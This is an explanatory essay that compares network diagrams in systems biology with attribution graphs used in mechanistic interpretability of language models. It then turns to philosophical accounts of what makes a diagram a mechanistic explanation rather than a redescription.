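# Network diagrams in systems biology and circuit explanations of neural networks

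## What do network diagrams of cells and of neural networks show?

A network diagram shows a set of items and the links between them. In mathematical terms it is a graph, with the items as nodes and the links as edges, and an edge may have a direction, a sign and a strength. Biologists draw network diagrams of the molecules in a cell to work out how thousands of genes, proteins and small chemicals together make the cell grow, divide or respond to a drug. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal activity of artificial neural networks to find out how they compute their outputs, now draw similar diagrams of language models. Nodes and edges stand for different things in different kinds of diagram, so what a reader may conclude from an arrow also differs.

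### Three diagrams of a cell

Systems biology studies how the parts of a cell or an organism work together. Systems biologists measure many molecules at once and build mathematical models of how they affect each other. The field grew quickly around 2000, when genome projects were giving biologists nearly complete lists of the genes of yeast, worms, flies and, soon after, humans. These lists did not show how the parts of a cell interact, and biologists used network diagrams to record those interactions.

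The oldest kind of cell network diagram is the pathway map, which shows the reactions or signals that take a cell from one molecular state to another. Pathway maps are curated, meaning that experts assemble them by hand from many published experiments. In a map of glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar, the first arrow leads from glucose to glucose-6-phosphate and is labelled with the enzyme hexokinase. The next arrow, labelled with a different enzyme, leads to fructose-6-phosphate. The nodes represent substances, and each arrow represents a chemical conversion.

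An interaction network shows which molecules associate with each other. Its edges usually represent physical binding between two proteins, and biologists call the full set of such interactions in a cell its interactome. In the human interactome, for example, an edge connects p53, a protein that stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing, to the protein MDM2. The edge has no arrowhead because binding has no direction. It doesn't show when the two proteins bind or what happens when they do.

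In a gene regulatory network, an arrow from one gene to another means that the protein made from the first changes how actively the cell reads the second. The arrow's sign is positive for activation and negative for repression. The arrow from p53 to MDM2 is positive because the p53 protein switches on the MDM2 gene. A pathway map of the cell's response to DNA damage would include an edge from MDM2 to p53, because the MDM2 protein marks p53 for destruction. Together, the two edges show a feedback loop in which more p53 leads to more MDM2, which brings p53 down again. The interaction network doesn't show this loop, because it connects p53 and MDM2 with a line that has no direction or sign.

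### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", to which it gave a probability of 98%. A person would need two steps to answer, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might take the same two steps, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

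The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then keeps one running vector for every token position, which researchers call the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that every layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers use this sum to divide a later quantity into contributions from earlier parts of the model.

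Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads, and each head computes a "query" and a "key" for every position. The match between the query at one position and the keys at the others determines the attention pattern, a table of weights for how much each position receives from each earlier one. A separate calculation determines what content the head moves. In the Dallas prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", and the vector there has no information about Dallas until an attention head moves it there.

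The second block is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a much larger set of units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them and maps the result back to the original size. Barez and colleagues note that MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

A diagram that draws each neuron in a network as a node is hard to interpret because many neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic and noted that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single edge between them covers 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one at a time.

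They also found that InceptionV1 mixes concepts within single neurons. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so the network can still distinguish them later, and it needs fewer neurons. This is called superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the network's activity that each stand for one concept, and use those as nodes.

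### How researchers build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the method behind the Dallas diagram. The method produces an attribution graph, which covers one prompt and one output token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies the same algorithm to open models from the Qwen-3 family and lists its steps in order.

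Researchers first train transcoders, which are networks that imitate MLPs. A transcoder receives the same input *h* as the MLP and is trained to produce the same output, but through a very wide middle layer in which few units are active at once. The middle layer is *z* = *f*(*Eh* + *b*) and the imitated output is *Dz* + *c*, where *E* and *D* are learned matrices (the encoder and the decoder), *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and *f* sets weak signals to zero. Training penalises the squared difference from the true MLP output and the amount of activity in *z*. Each unit of *z* is a feature. Its row in *E* determines what activates it, and its column in *D* is the vector it adds to the output when active. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer, while the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features in total. To label a feature, researchers read the texts on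 which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely.

A transcoder may write to one layer or to many. Ameisen and colleagues preferred a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the average path from input to output, which had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the team acknowledged that its causal structure differs from the model's, so a real chain of mutual reinforcement may be missing from it.

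Next, the researchers replaced the MLP layers with the transcoders to make the replacement model, a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best version had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Small errors at one layer feed into the next and grow.

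To get closer to the original model, the researchers build a *local* replacement model for the one prompt they want to study. They run the original on that prompt, record all its attention patterns and normalisation factors (the numbers by which it rescales the residual stream), and hold both fixed. Everything between the output of one feature and the input of the next then consists of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The researchers can therefore calculate exactly how much one feature contributes to another, but the calculation leaves out how the model computed its attention patterns.

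At each layer and token position they also add an error node, a vector equal to whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce there. With these nodes included, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the match to the error nodes, which make up for everything the transcoders miss. Ameisen and colleagues compared the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. Error nodes send edges to other nodes but receive none, so a researcher cannot trace a path back beyond them. When the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

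The graph now has four types of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The strength of an edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

edge(*s* → *t*) = activation of *s* × effective weight from *s* to *t*.

The effective weight is the sum of all the linear routes from the vector that *s* writes to the vector that *t* reads, both along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. In an example with invented numbers, a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 onto a Texas feature, so the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the Texas feature's other incoming edges add up to 1, its total input is 3, and the Dallas feature contributes two thirds of it. On a prompt about Paris, the Dallas feature would have an activation of zero and the edge would be absent. An edge in an attribution graph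 is therefore a quantity from one run of the model, unlike the line between p53 and MDM2.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the algorithm next prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and the influence of a node on the output is the sum of the strengths of all paths from that node to the output. If *A* is the table of rescaled edges, the table of total influences is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, with one term for each path length. Hanna and Ameisen kept the top nodes that together make up 80% of the influence, and the top edges that make up 98%.

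Researchers choose how much of a graph to keep. Ameisen and colleagues showed how pruning reduced completeness on a prompt that asks for an acronym. They measured completeness as the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. A lenient threshold left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, the default left 55 nodes and 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and 0.58. Many pruned graphs are far larger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

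In the last step, a researcher manually merges features that play a similar part on this prompt into a supernode and labels it. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, for instance by clustering features with similar decoder vectors, but found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed. The boxes in a published diagram therefore partly reflect the researcher's judgement about which differences between features matter.

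### The graph for Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues reduced the Dallas graph to six supernodes between the prompt and the output.

| Supernode | What its features have in common | Main edges to |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | the city in the prompt | Texas; say "Austin" |
| state | the word "state" | Texas |
| capital | the word "capital", or the idea of a capital in several languages | say a capital |
| Texas | various contexts to do with Texas, none specific to one city | say "Austin"; the output "Austin" |
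| say a capital | make the names of capitals more likely as output | say "Austin"; the output "Austin" |
| say "Austin" | make the token "Austin" more likely as output | the output "Austin" |

In the main route, Dallas activates Texas with some help from "state". In parallel, "capital" activates "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" then both raise the probability of Austin, directly and through "say Austin". This is the two-step inference that a person would make. Another edge runs straight from Dallas to "say Austin", bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call it a shortcut and conclude that it exists alongside the two-step route. Dallas, Texas and "say Austin" form what biologists call a feedforward loop, a pattern in which A affects C both directly and through B.

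The group labels are simpler than the features they cover. One feature in the "say Austin" group is active on texts about landmarks in central Texas, and the researchers put it in that group because its strongest effect on this prompt is to promote the word "Austin". Each feature in the Texas group responds to something more specific than Texas, and together they represent the general idea of the state only in the context of this question.

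A rebuilt version of the graph suggests how much such a drawing omits. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) traced nearly the same prompt through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and got a graph of 1,182 features. The hand-made version on Neuronpedia, a public website for such graphs, keeps 21 of them, grouped into five supernodes. Its completeness is 0.70, but only 0.30 of the influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output passes through the features in the drawing. Birardi and Paulo's rule-based method placed 458 features into eight supernodes and raised the two figures to 0.83 and 0.53. A diagram with five boxes may still show the most important steps, even though most of the influence from prompt to output bypasses them.

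The Texas step does not seem to depend on one annotator's judgment. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that an automatic labelling method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts of this type. In two of the three failures, the method missed a feature that was present; in the third, the pruned graph had no such feature. Automatic graphs also contain clutter that people tend to leave out. When *ADAG* (2026) applied another automatic method to the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, the graph included many supernodes about other states and their capitals, which hardly affected the answer.

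### How interpretability came to sound like biology

The biological vocabulary goes back to the circuits programme that Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others began at OpenAI. In *Zoom In* they compared their work to the first use of microscopes on living tissue, and modelled their three claims about neural networks on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. (They noted that Schwann's third claim, about how cells form, was badly wrong.) They called the study of circuits a "cellular biology of deep learning". They took the term "circuit motif", for a pattern that recurs across many networks, from systems biology. They hoped that understanding one motif would help researchers understand every graph that contains it. OpenAI also released Microscope, a companion collection of feature images from nine vision models, which it likened to the "model organisms" that biologists concentrate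 on.

Five years later, Lindsey and colleagues put the analogy in the title of a paper. They argued that a simple training procedure produces intricate mechanisms in a language model much as evolution does in living things, and that researchers should study both in the same spirit. They compared the attribution graph to a diagram from neuroscience, the "wiring diagram" of a brain. They also warned against taking the likeness of features to cells too literally, since biologists know what a cell is and the notion of a feature is still vague. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, similarly calls circuit research a sort of connectomics, after the field that maps the connections in nervous systems.

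Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, expect interpretability to need models at several levels, as biology does. Biologists use models ranging from molecular biology through systems biology to ecology because each is good for different predictions and interventions. The three also thought that existing interpretability tools ("microscopes") were already good enough for researchers to spend more of their time using them to study neural networks ("biology").

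### Explanation or restatement

Researchers describe attribution graphs in different ways. Hanna and Ameisen write that a graph with labelled and grouped features "serves as a mechanistic explanation" of what the model does on a given input. In the joint report, Hanna, Owen Lewis and Ameisen call the graphs "execution traces", which can show the steps by which a model got from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how it stores facts in general. Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses to test, and say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

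In the Dallas graph, the error nodes and frozen attention patterns guarantee that the local replacement model outputs "Austin", so its agreement with the original model is no evidence for the graph. A person could also have drawn most of the arrows without examining the model, knowing only that Dallas is in Texas, that the capital of Texas is Austin, and that the question asked for a capital.

However, the graph has an edge that runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin", bypassing Texas, which no atlas would show. The Texas node also implies that the model would name a different capital if someone replaced that step and left the rest alone. This could turn out to be false, and Lindsey and colleagues went on to test it. Whether the graph explains the answer or only restates it as a diagram depends on how many testable implications like this it has and how many of them are true.

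## What separates an explanation from a redescription?

A redescription summarizes what a system did, in new words or a picture, but doesn't show what the system would do if someone changed part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the example of someone who says a powder causes hallucinations because it has a "hallucinogenic virtue". The statement is true, but it only repeats the fact that needed explaining. Someone who knew what the powder does in the brain could say what would block its effect.

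Redescriptions are harder to recognise when they are precise. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) gives several examples of models that predict accurately without explaining. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, but not the reason it emits those and no others. Craver's main example is the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. The equations drew on established physics, such as Ohm's law, and reproduced the electrical behaviour of many kinds of neuron. But Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the pulse, because they had only a sketchy idea of what in the cell membrane produced it.

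Philosophers call a model phenomenal if it describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and what modifies the result, but not the causes inside the mechanism. Phenomenal models can still do more than redescribe. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, for example, also give the voltage for a stimulus nobody has tried.

Craver wants more than this for a practical reason. He adopts the philosopher James Woodward's view that someone with an explanation can answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. A phenomenal model is enough to answer some of these questions, but an explanation lets us answer more because it shows why a relation holds and therefore when it would fail. On this view, explanations are deeper when they cover a wider range of changes.

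Craver uses the psychologist Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees to show what can go wrong without an explanation. The animals used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube that had a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut, which kept the peanut out of the trap. Povinelli then turned the tube over so that the trap was harmless, and the chimpanzees went on using the far end. They had learned a rule that worked but apparently not why it worked, so they could not tell when it was no longer needed.

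### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the best-known account of what Hodgkin and Huxley lacked. On this account, explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it. The paper defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. Entities are things such as ions and proteins, and activities are what they do, such as binding, pushing or opening. The organisation covers where the entities are, how they are shaped, and the order and speed of their activities.

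One example is the sodium channel, a protein in the nerve cell's membrane. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. When a pulse arrives, the change in voltage repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of the protein, which rotates and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then move into the pore, where their charges let sodium ions in and keep other ions out. The inflow of sodium raises the voltage inside to a peak of about +50 millivolts. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the same rise, but the account of the channel also lets a biologist work out what would happen if a mutation removed the charges from the corkscrew.

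Machamer and colleagues argue that in a diagram such as A → B → C, the explanation lies in the arrows, and whoever draws an arrow should be able to name the activity it stands for. If nobody can, the explanation has a gap there. They consider "cause" and "interact" too general to fill it, and prefer verbs such as "repel" and "rotate".

Every such account has to stop somewhere. Molecular biologists usually stop at chemical bonds rather than quantum physics, because their field takes bonding as basic. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out" and note that the stopping point differs between fields and changes over time. A neural network computes every answer by adding and multiplying, so an explanation of one particular answer needs activities at a higher level than arithmetic, such as an attention head moving information about Dallas to the last word of the prompt.

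### Sketches and conjectures

Few accounts of a mechanism are complete. Craver places them on a scale from a sketch, which has gaps, to an ideally complete description. Some sketches mark their gaps with question marks or empty boxes. In others, the gaps are hidden by what he calls filler terms, such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode" and "represent". A filler term is harmless as a placeholder for later work, but researchers who forget that it is one have only "an illusion of understanding".

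In the Dallas graph, "activates" is partly a filler term. The arrow from Dallas to Texas has an exact strength, but the graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it does not show why an attention head took information from the word "Dallas".

Critics have accused philosophers in this tradition of demanding endless detail, but Craver himself says that an ideally complete description would be too unwieldy to use and enlighten nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he and David Kaplan later held that *some* details are necessary, but that more are not always better. It also distinguishes schemas, such as "DNA → RNA → protein", which leave out a great deal that biologists can fill in, from sketches, which have gaps that nobody can fill yet.

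A detailed account can also be wrong about the system. A slide rule multiplies by sliding two logarithmic scales past each other, and its answers agree with a person's, but most people don't multiply that way. A description of the slide rule is what Craver calls a how-possibly model of human multiplication, a conjecture about parts that could produce the result. A how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. Kaplan and Craver turned this distinction into a requirement that a model's variables correspond to components of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between those components.

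This requirement applies directly to attribution graphs because they come from a replacement model. A transcoder might produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the original model's, as probably happened when the cross-layer version collapsed the chain of Copenhagen features.

### Deciding which parts belong

A worm contains many parts that have nothing to do with how it moves, and a correct explanation has to leave them out. Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Suppose that S is the whole system and X is a candidate component. X belongs to the mechanism for something S does if three conditions hold:

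1. X is a part of S.
2. Some change to X's activity changes what S does.
3. Some change to what S does changes X's activity.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) discusses the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. To test a touch-sensitive neuron, a biologist would silence it and see whether the worm still backed away, and would also touch the worm and see whether the neuron fired.

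Critics objected that the third condition makes no sense under Woodward's definition of an intervention. An ideal intervention changes one variable and affects a second, if at all, only through the first. But the worm's backing away consists partly of its neurons firing. Making the worm back away therefore already changes the neurons, so the behavior and the firing are not separate enough for one to cause the other.

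Craver and colleagues responded by treating the mechanism as a process that runs from an input, the touch, to an output, the movement. A component is then whatever lies causally between the two. One experiment changes the input and measures the component, another changes the component and measures the output, and the two must match. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reject this version too, and deny that it keeps the spirit of the original while removing its confusions.

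The dispute is mainly about what it means for a part to constitute a whole. Many critics accept the original test as an account of the evidence biologists use, and the revised version applies easily to a language model, which computes in order from prompt to answer. If the Texas features are a component of the Dallas inference, changing the city in the prompt should change them, and changing them should change the answer. A part that fails the test may still be a component, because Craver offered the test only as a sufficient condition. For example, a neuron with a backup could contribute to the movement even though the worm moves normally without it.

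### Can the shape of a network explain?

Many network diagrams in biology do not specify any activities. In 2016 Craver argued that such a diagram explains something only if its nodes and edges represent the right causal structure, and he raised two puzzles for anyone who disagrees.

Neuroscientists often build a "functional network" by dividing a brain scan into small blocks and joining two blocks with an edge if their activity rises and falls together. Craver denied that these networks explain anything, because the blocks may not be working parts of the brain and a correlation may not reflect any influence of one on the other. A barometer's reading and a storm, for example, are correlated because a fall in air pressure causes both.

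The other puzzle is about the direction of explanation. The city of Königsberg had four areas of land joined by seven bridges, and each area had an odd number of bridges. Leonhard Euler proved that a walk over every bridge exactly once is possible only if at most two areas have an odd number, so the layout explains why nobody managed the walk. By the same theorem, if someone completes such a walk in another town, at most two areas there have an odd number of bridges, but the walk does not explain why the builders put the bridges where they did. The graph and the mathematics are the same in both cases. The explanation runs from the layout to the walk because bridges limit where people can walk, a fact that is not in the graph.

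Philippe Huneman and Daniel Kostić defend topological explanation, which appeals to the shape of a network. According to *Are topological explanations really free of mechanisms?*, philosophers largely agree that in such an explanation a physical property of a system is explained solely by its topological properties, but they disagree about what "explained by" means. Huneman's main example is robustness. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with *k* edges is roughly *ck*<sup>−γ</sup>, where *c* and γ are constants, so most nodes have few edges and a few hubs have very many. If nodes fail at random, the failures will mostly miss the hubs and the network will stay connected. Huneman counts this explanation as non-mechanistic because it lists no activities and follows no process from start to finish.

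Brigandt, Green and O'Malley, in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, accept this as an explanation and add another about the immune system's vulnerability to HIV. The human immune system's signaling network is shaped like a bow tie, with the CD4+ T-cells at the knot. HIV attacks those cells, and the damage spreads widely because so many routes pass through them. They also report doubts about the evidence for such shapes. Researchers dispute whether gene regulatory networks are scale-free, and a typical diagram combines every interaction anyone has measured, including ones that never occur at the same time or place.

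An explanation based on a network's shape can leave out how one node affects another, but it usually still depends on the edges standing for causal effects. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* describes a proposal that disorders persist in people whose symptoms form a densely connected network, because the symptoms keep setting each other off. Dense connections would explain persistence if, say, sleeplessness causes worry and worry causes sleeplessness. If the two only tend to occur together, the density summarises the patients' records without explaining why the patients stay ill.

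Arnon Levy and William Bechtel take a position between the two camps. They argue that a wiring diagram can explain mechanistically without naming the molecules, because it shows the organisation that produces the behaviour. In a feedforward loop, the behaviour may depend on the last node needing both signals and the indirect one arriving late. Any set of molecules with that arrangement would behave similarly.

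Zednik (2018), in *Models and Mechanisms in Network Neuroscience*, answers Craver by treating correlational networks as sketches, or first approximations of the parts and their organisation. He adds that neuroscientists seldom rely on a network diagram alone. *C. elegans* has a complete wiring diagram, but the diagram does not show how the worm steers towards the source of a chemical. Eduardo Izquierdo and Randall Beer reduced it to a minimal circuit with four kinds of neuron, put the circuit into a simulated body and searched for connection strengths that made the body steer well. The simulated worm also resembled real ones in ways they had not aimed for, such as how sharply it turned at different angles to the source. They then analysed the simulated motor neurons' activity over time and predicted how the real neurons would behave. In Zednik's account, the diagram contributes to an explanation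 it could not supply alone. Craver could agree, since the simulation and the prediction tie the diagram to causes.

### Mechanisms that need mathematics

Biologists can explain some simple mechanisms with a diagram, because a reader can follow the steps in their head. Brigandt and colleagues argue that a diagram isn't enough for complex mechanisms, and use Bechtel's example of circadian rhythms, the daily cycles in most organisms. A diagram can show every gene and protein involved and every feedback loop between them, but not that protein levels will keep rising and falling day after day, because that depends on the delays, the protein concentrations and how the loops combine. Biologists need equations to work this out, and Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen call the result a dynamic mechanistic explanation.

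Brigandt and colleagues also deny that all of systems biology aims at mechanisms. Some modellers want to control a system. Plant scientists, for example, would like to reduce lignin, which hardens cell walls and makes plants harder to turn into fuel. One model of how plants make lignin relied on estimated values, but it reliably showed that changing certain components would change the amount of lignin. The modellers learned what to adjust without explaining the whole pathway. This complicates Craver's practical argument, since people can sometimes control a system with only a partial explanation of it.

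Other researchers ask why many different systems share the same design. When a bacterium meets a repellent chemical, it changes how often it tumbles, and then returns exactly to its earlier rate even though the chemical is still there. Engineers build systems with the same property by means of integral feedback. The system adds up its errors over time in a quantity *x*, whose rate of change is

d*x*/d*t* = *y* − *y*₀,

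where *y* is the actual output and *y*₀ the desired one, and *x* then acts back on the output. The system can settle only when *x* stops changing, which requires *y* = *y*₀ whatever the level of the chemical. Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues proved in 2000 that, at least among linear systems, every system that adapts perfectly in this way must contain integral feedback. Their theorem explains why bacteria and engineered devices share a form of organisation. It does not tell a biologist which proteins do the work in the bacterium.

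The philosopher Lauren Ross makes a related distinction between mechanisms and pathways. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her view, a pathway shows the routes along which causes can act in a system, and many phenomena may depend on the same routes. A mechanism is the particular set of interactions behind one phenomenon. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it is closer to a record of the routes taken in one case than to a map of the available routes.

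### What philosophers say about interpretability

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They say most work on explaining AI develops separate tools for separate situations, such as highlighting the parts of an input that most influenced one decision. Such tools do not show how a system will behave in new situations. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would not have explained why CLIP's answer followed the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

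One circuit explanation describes how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others grouped its neurons by what they respond to and traced the connections back to the input. They also considered a rival hypothesis, that the neurons recognise a limited set of curved objects and not curves in general. Tests with artificial images counted against it, because the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour and whether or not the shapes were filled in. Finally, one researcher built a new circuit with the same design by setting its weights by hand, and its responses closely resembled the original's. By itself, the hand-built circuit shows only that the design could detect curves. It counts as evidence about InceptionV1 because the researchers had worked out the design from that model's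 weights.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, are wary of the idea that a network has one true set of parts. When researchers train a larger dictionary of features on the same model, a single feature often splits into several narrower ones, and many take this to mean they have not yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues would instead judge a set of parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which may vary with the purpose. They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level.

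The word "feature" has two meanings that are easy to mix up. It can mean something inside the model, such as a direction in its activity, or what that thing represents, such as the state of Texas. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. An experiment may show that a direction affects the model's answer without establishing whether "Texas" is the right label for it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more confident that there is a single target. They hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on its learned representations, and that researchers can extract this explanation. They therefore define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things present in it, trace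 causes step by step and can be falsified.

An explanation of a neural network can be behaviourally or explanatorily faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the model's own across a range of inputs. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both return 5,050, but a description of one would be a poor explanation of the other because their intermediate steps differ.

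This definition rules out many how-possibly accounts, but an explanation must also produce the matching values itself. The local replacement model behind an attribution graph matches the original model's values only when its error nodes are included. The definition also doesn't decide between the views of Ayonrinde and Jaburi and those of Williams and colleagues, since two different sets of features can add up to the same values.

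Both projects also assume that people can understand the algorithms that let neural networks handle new cases, a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Kästner and Crook see little reason to doubt it, and expect researchers to invent new concepts where the old ones fail, as biologists have done. The curve detectors support their view, but people already had the concept of a curve.

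### Seven tests for a diagram

These philosophers disagree about which explanations count as mechanistic, but their arguments suggest what to check when someone claims that a diagram explains how a particular system produced a particular behaviour.

1. Each edge has a stated meaning, such as binding, correlation or a numerical contribution.
2. The diagram includes enough of the system to produce the behaviour, and leaves out parts that make no difference to it.
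3. The pattern is stronger than one would expect by chance. Brigandt and colleagues mention simulations in which feedforward loops became common merely through the way genes duplicate and disappear.
4. The arrows stand for known activities and not for filler terms.
5. Interventions on the parts have the effects that the diagram implies.
6. The evidence excludes rival accounts that would produce the same behaviour.
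7. The diagram correctly predicts cases that nobody used in drawing it.

Passing each test is a matter of degree, and not every purpose requires all seven. For example, someone who explains robustness by a network's shape can skip the fourth test, and a plant scientist who only wants less lignin may need only the fifth.

A diagram can record correlations accurately without explaining them. Suppose someone records the boiler, radiators, room temperature and bathroom light in a house every few minutes in January, and draws a line between any two that rise and fall together. The lines show real correlations between the boiler and the radiators, the radiators and the room temperature, and the boiler and the bathroom light. The boiler and the light are correlated because the family gets up at about the time the heating starts.

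The resident has not written down what the lines mean, so a visitor might take the line between the boiler and the light for a cable. The thermostat controls the boiler but is missing from the diagram, because its setting stayed at 20 degrees all month and something that never changes can't correlate with anything. The resident also hasn't checked how strongly any two appliances would correlate in a household with a regular routine. The resident might say that the boiler "drives" the radiators without knowing that a pump pushes hot water through them.

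Nobody has switched anything off to see what happens, either. Unplugging the bathroom light would leave the boiler running. The drawing would be the same whether a timer started the boiler at six each morning or a thermostat started it when the room had cooled overnight, so the resident cannot use it to predict what would happen if someone opened a window on a cold afternoon. A thermostat would start the boiler, and a timer would not. Opening the window would help to settle which one is there, and if the boiler started, the resident would have a reason to look for a thermostat missing from the drawing.

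## What did pathway maps teach biologists about arrows?

The arrows in a map of metabolism are easy to use because they all mean that one set of substances turns into another. Arrows in maps of cell signalling had no common meaning, and biologists spent decades trying to give them one. The edges of an attribution graph have an exact meaning, but it differs from what many readers would expect of an arrow.

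### The metabolic wall charts

By the mid-1950s biochemists had worked out dozens of metabolic pathways. Donald Nicholson, who taught bacterial metabolism at the University of Leeds, found that his students could memorise the pathways but couldn't fit them together. In *A Lifetime of Metabolism*, Nicholson (2006) recalls drawing his first combined chart in 1955, with stencils on tracing paper. A small biochemical firm, Koch-Light Laboratories, began printing the chart in 1960 and produced 800,000 copies in 18 editions over the next 28 years.

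In 1965 Gerhard Michal made two wall charts at the German company Boehringer Mannheim, one of metabolic pathways and one of larger molecular processes in the cell. According to ChemistryViews, more than 700,000 copies were printed. Roche, which now includes the company, has stopped updating and distributing the charts.

Each metabolic arrow on these charts stands for a chemical reaction, so every atom in the starting molecules must appear again in the products. In the first step of glycolysis, one molecule of glucose takes a phosphate group from one molecule of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier. The products are one molecule of glucose-6-phosphate and one of ADP, which is ATP without that phosphate group. Because reactions must balance, a biochemist who finds more product than the known reactions can supply has reason to look for a missing reaction.

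A reader can also work out from the map what happens when a reaction stops. Some medical students were afraid they would have to memorise Nicholson's chart, so he made them a version about inherited diseases. More than a hundred enzymes on the chart were known to cause disease when defective. In phenylketonuria, for example, the enzyme that converts phenylalanine to tyrosine doesn't work properly, and phenylalanine builds up in the blood. A student who had never heard of the disease could predict this buildup from the arrow. The arrow doesn't show how fast the reaction runs, so biologists later had to add the rates when they turned these maps into calculations.

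### What a signalling arrow could mean

A signalling pathway passes on a change of state, such as the one that starts when a hormone reaches the cell's surface. An enzyme in the pathway can switch on many copies of the next protein without being used up, so the atoms at the two ends of the arrow don't have to balance. Kohn and Aladjem (2006), in *Circuit diagrams for biological networks*, contrast the clear maps of metabolism with signalling networks, which are hard to draw because a diagram has to show so much information about each molecule and so many cross-connections between pathways.

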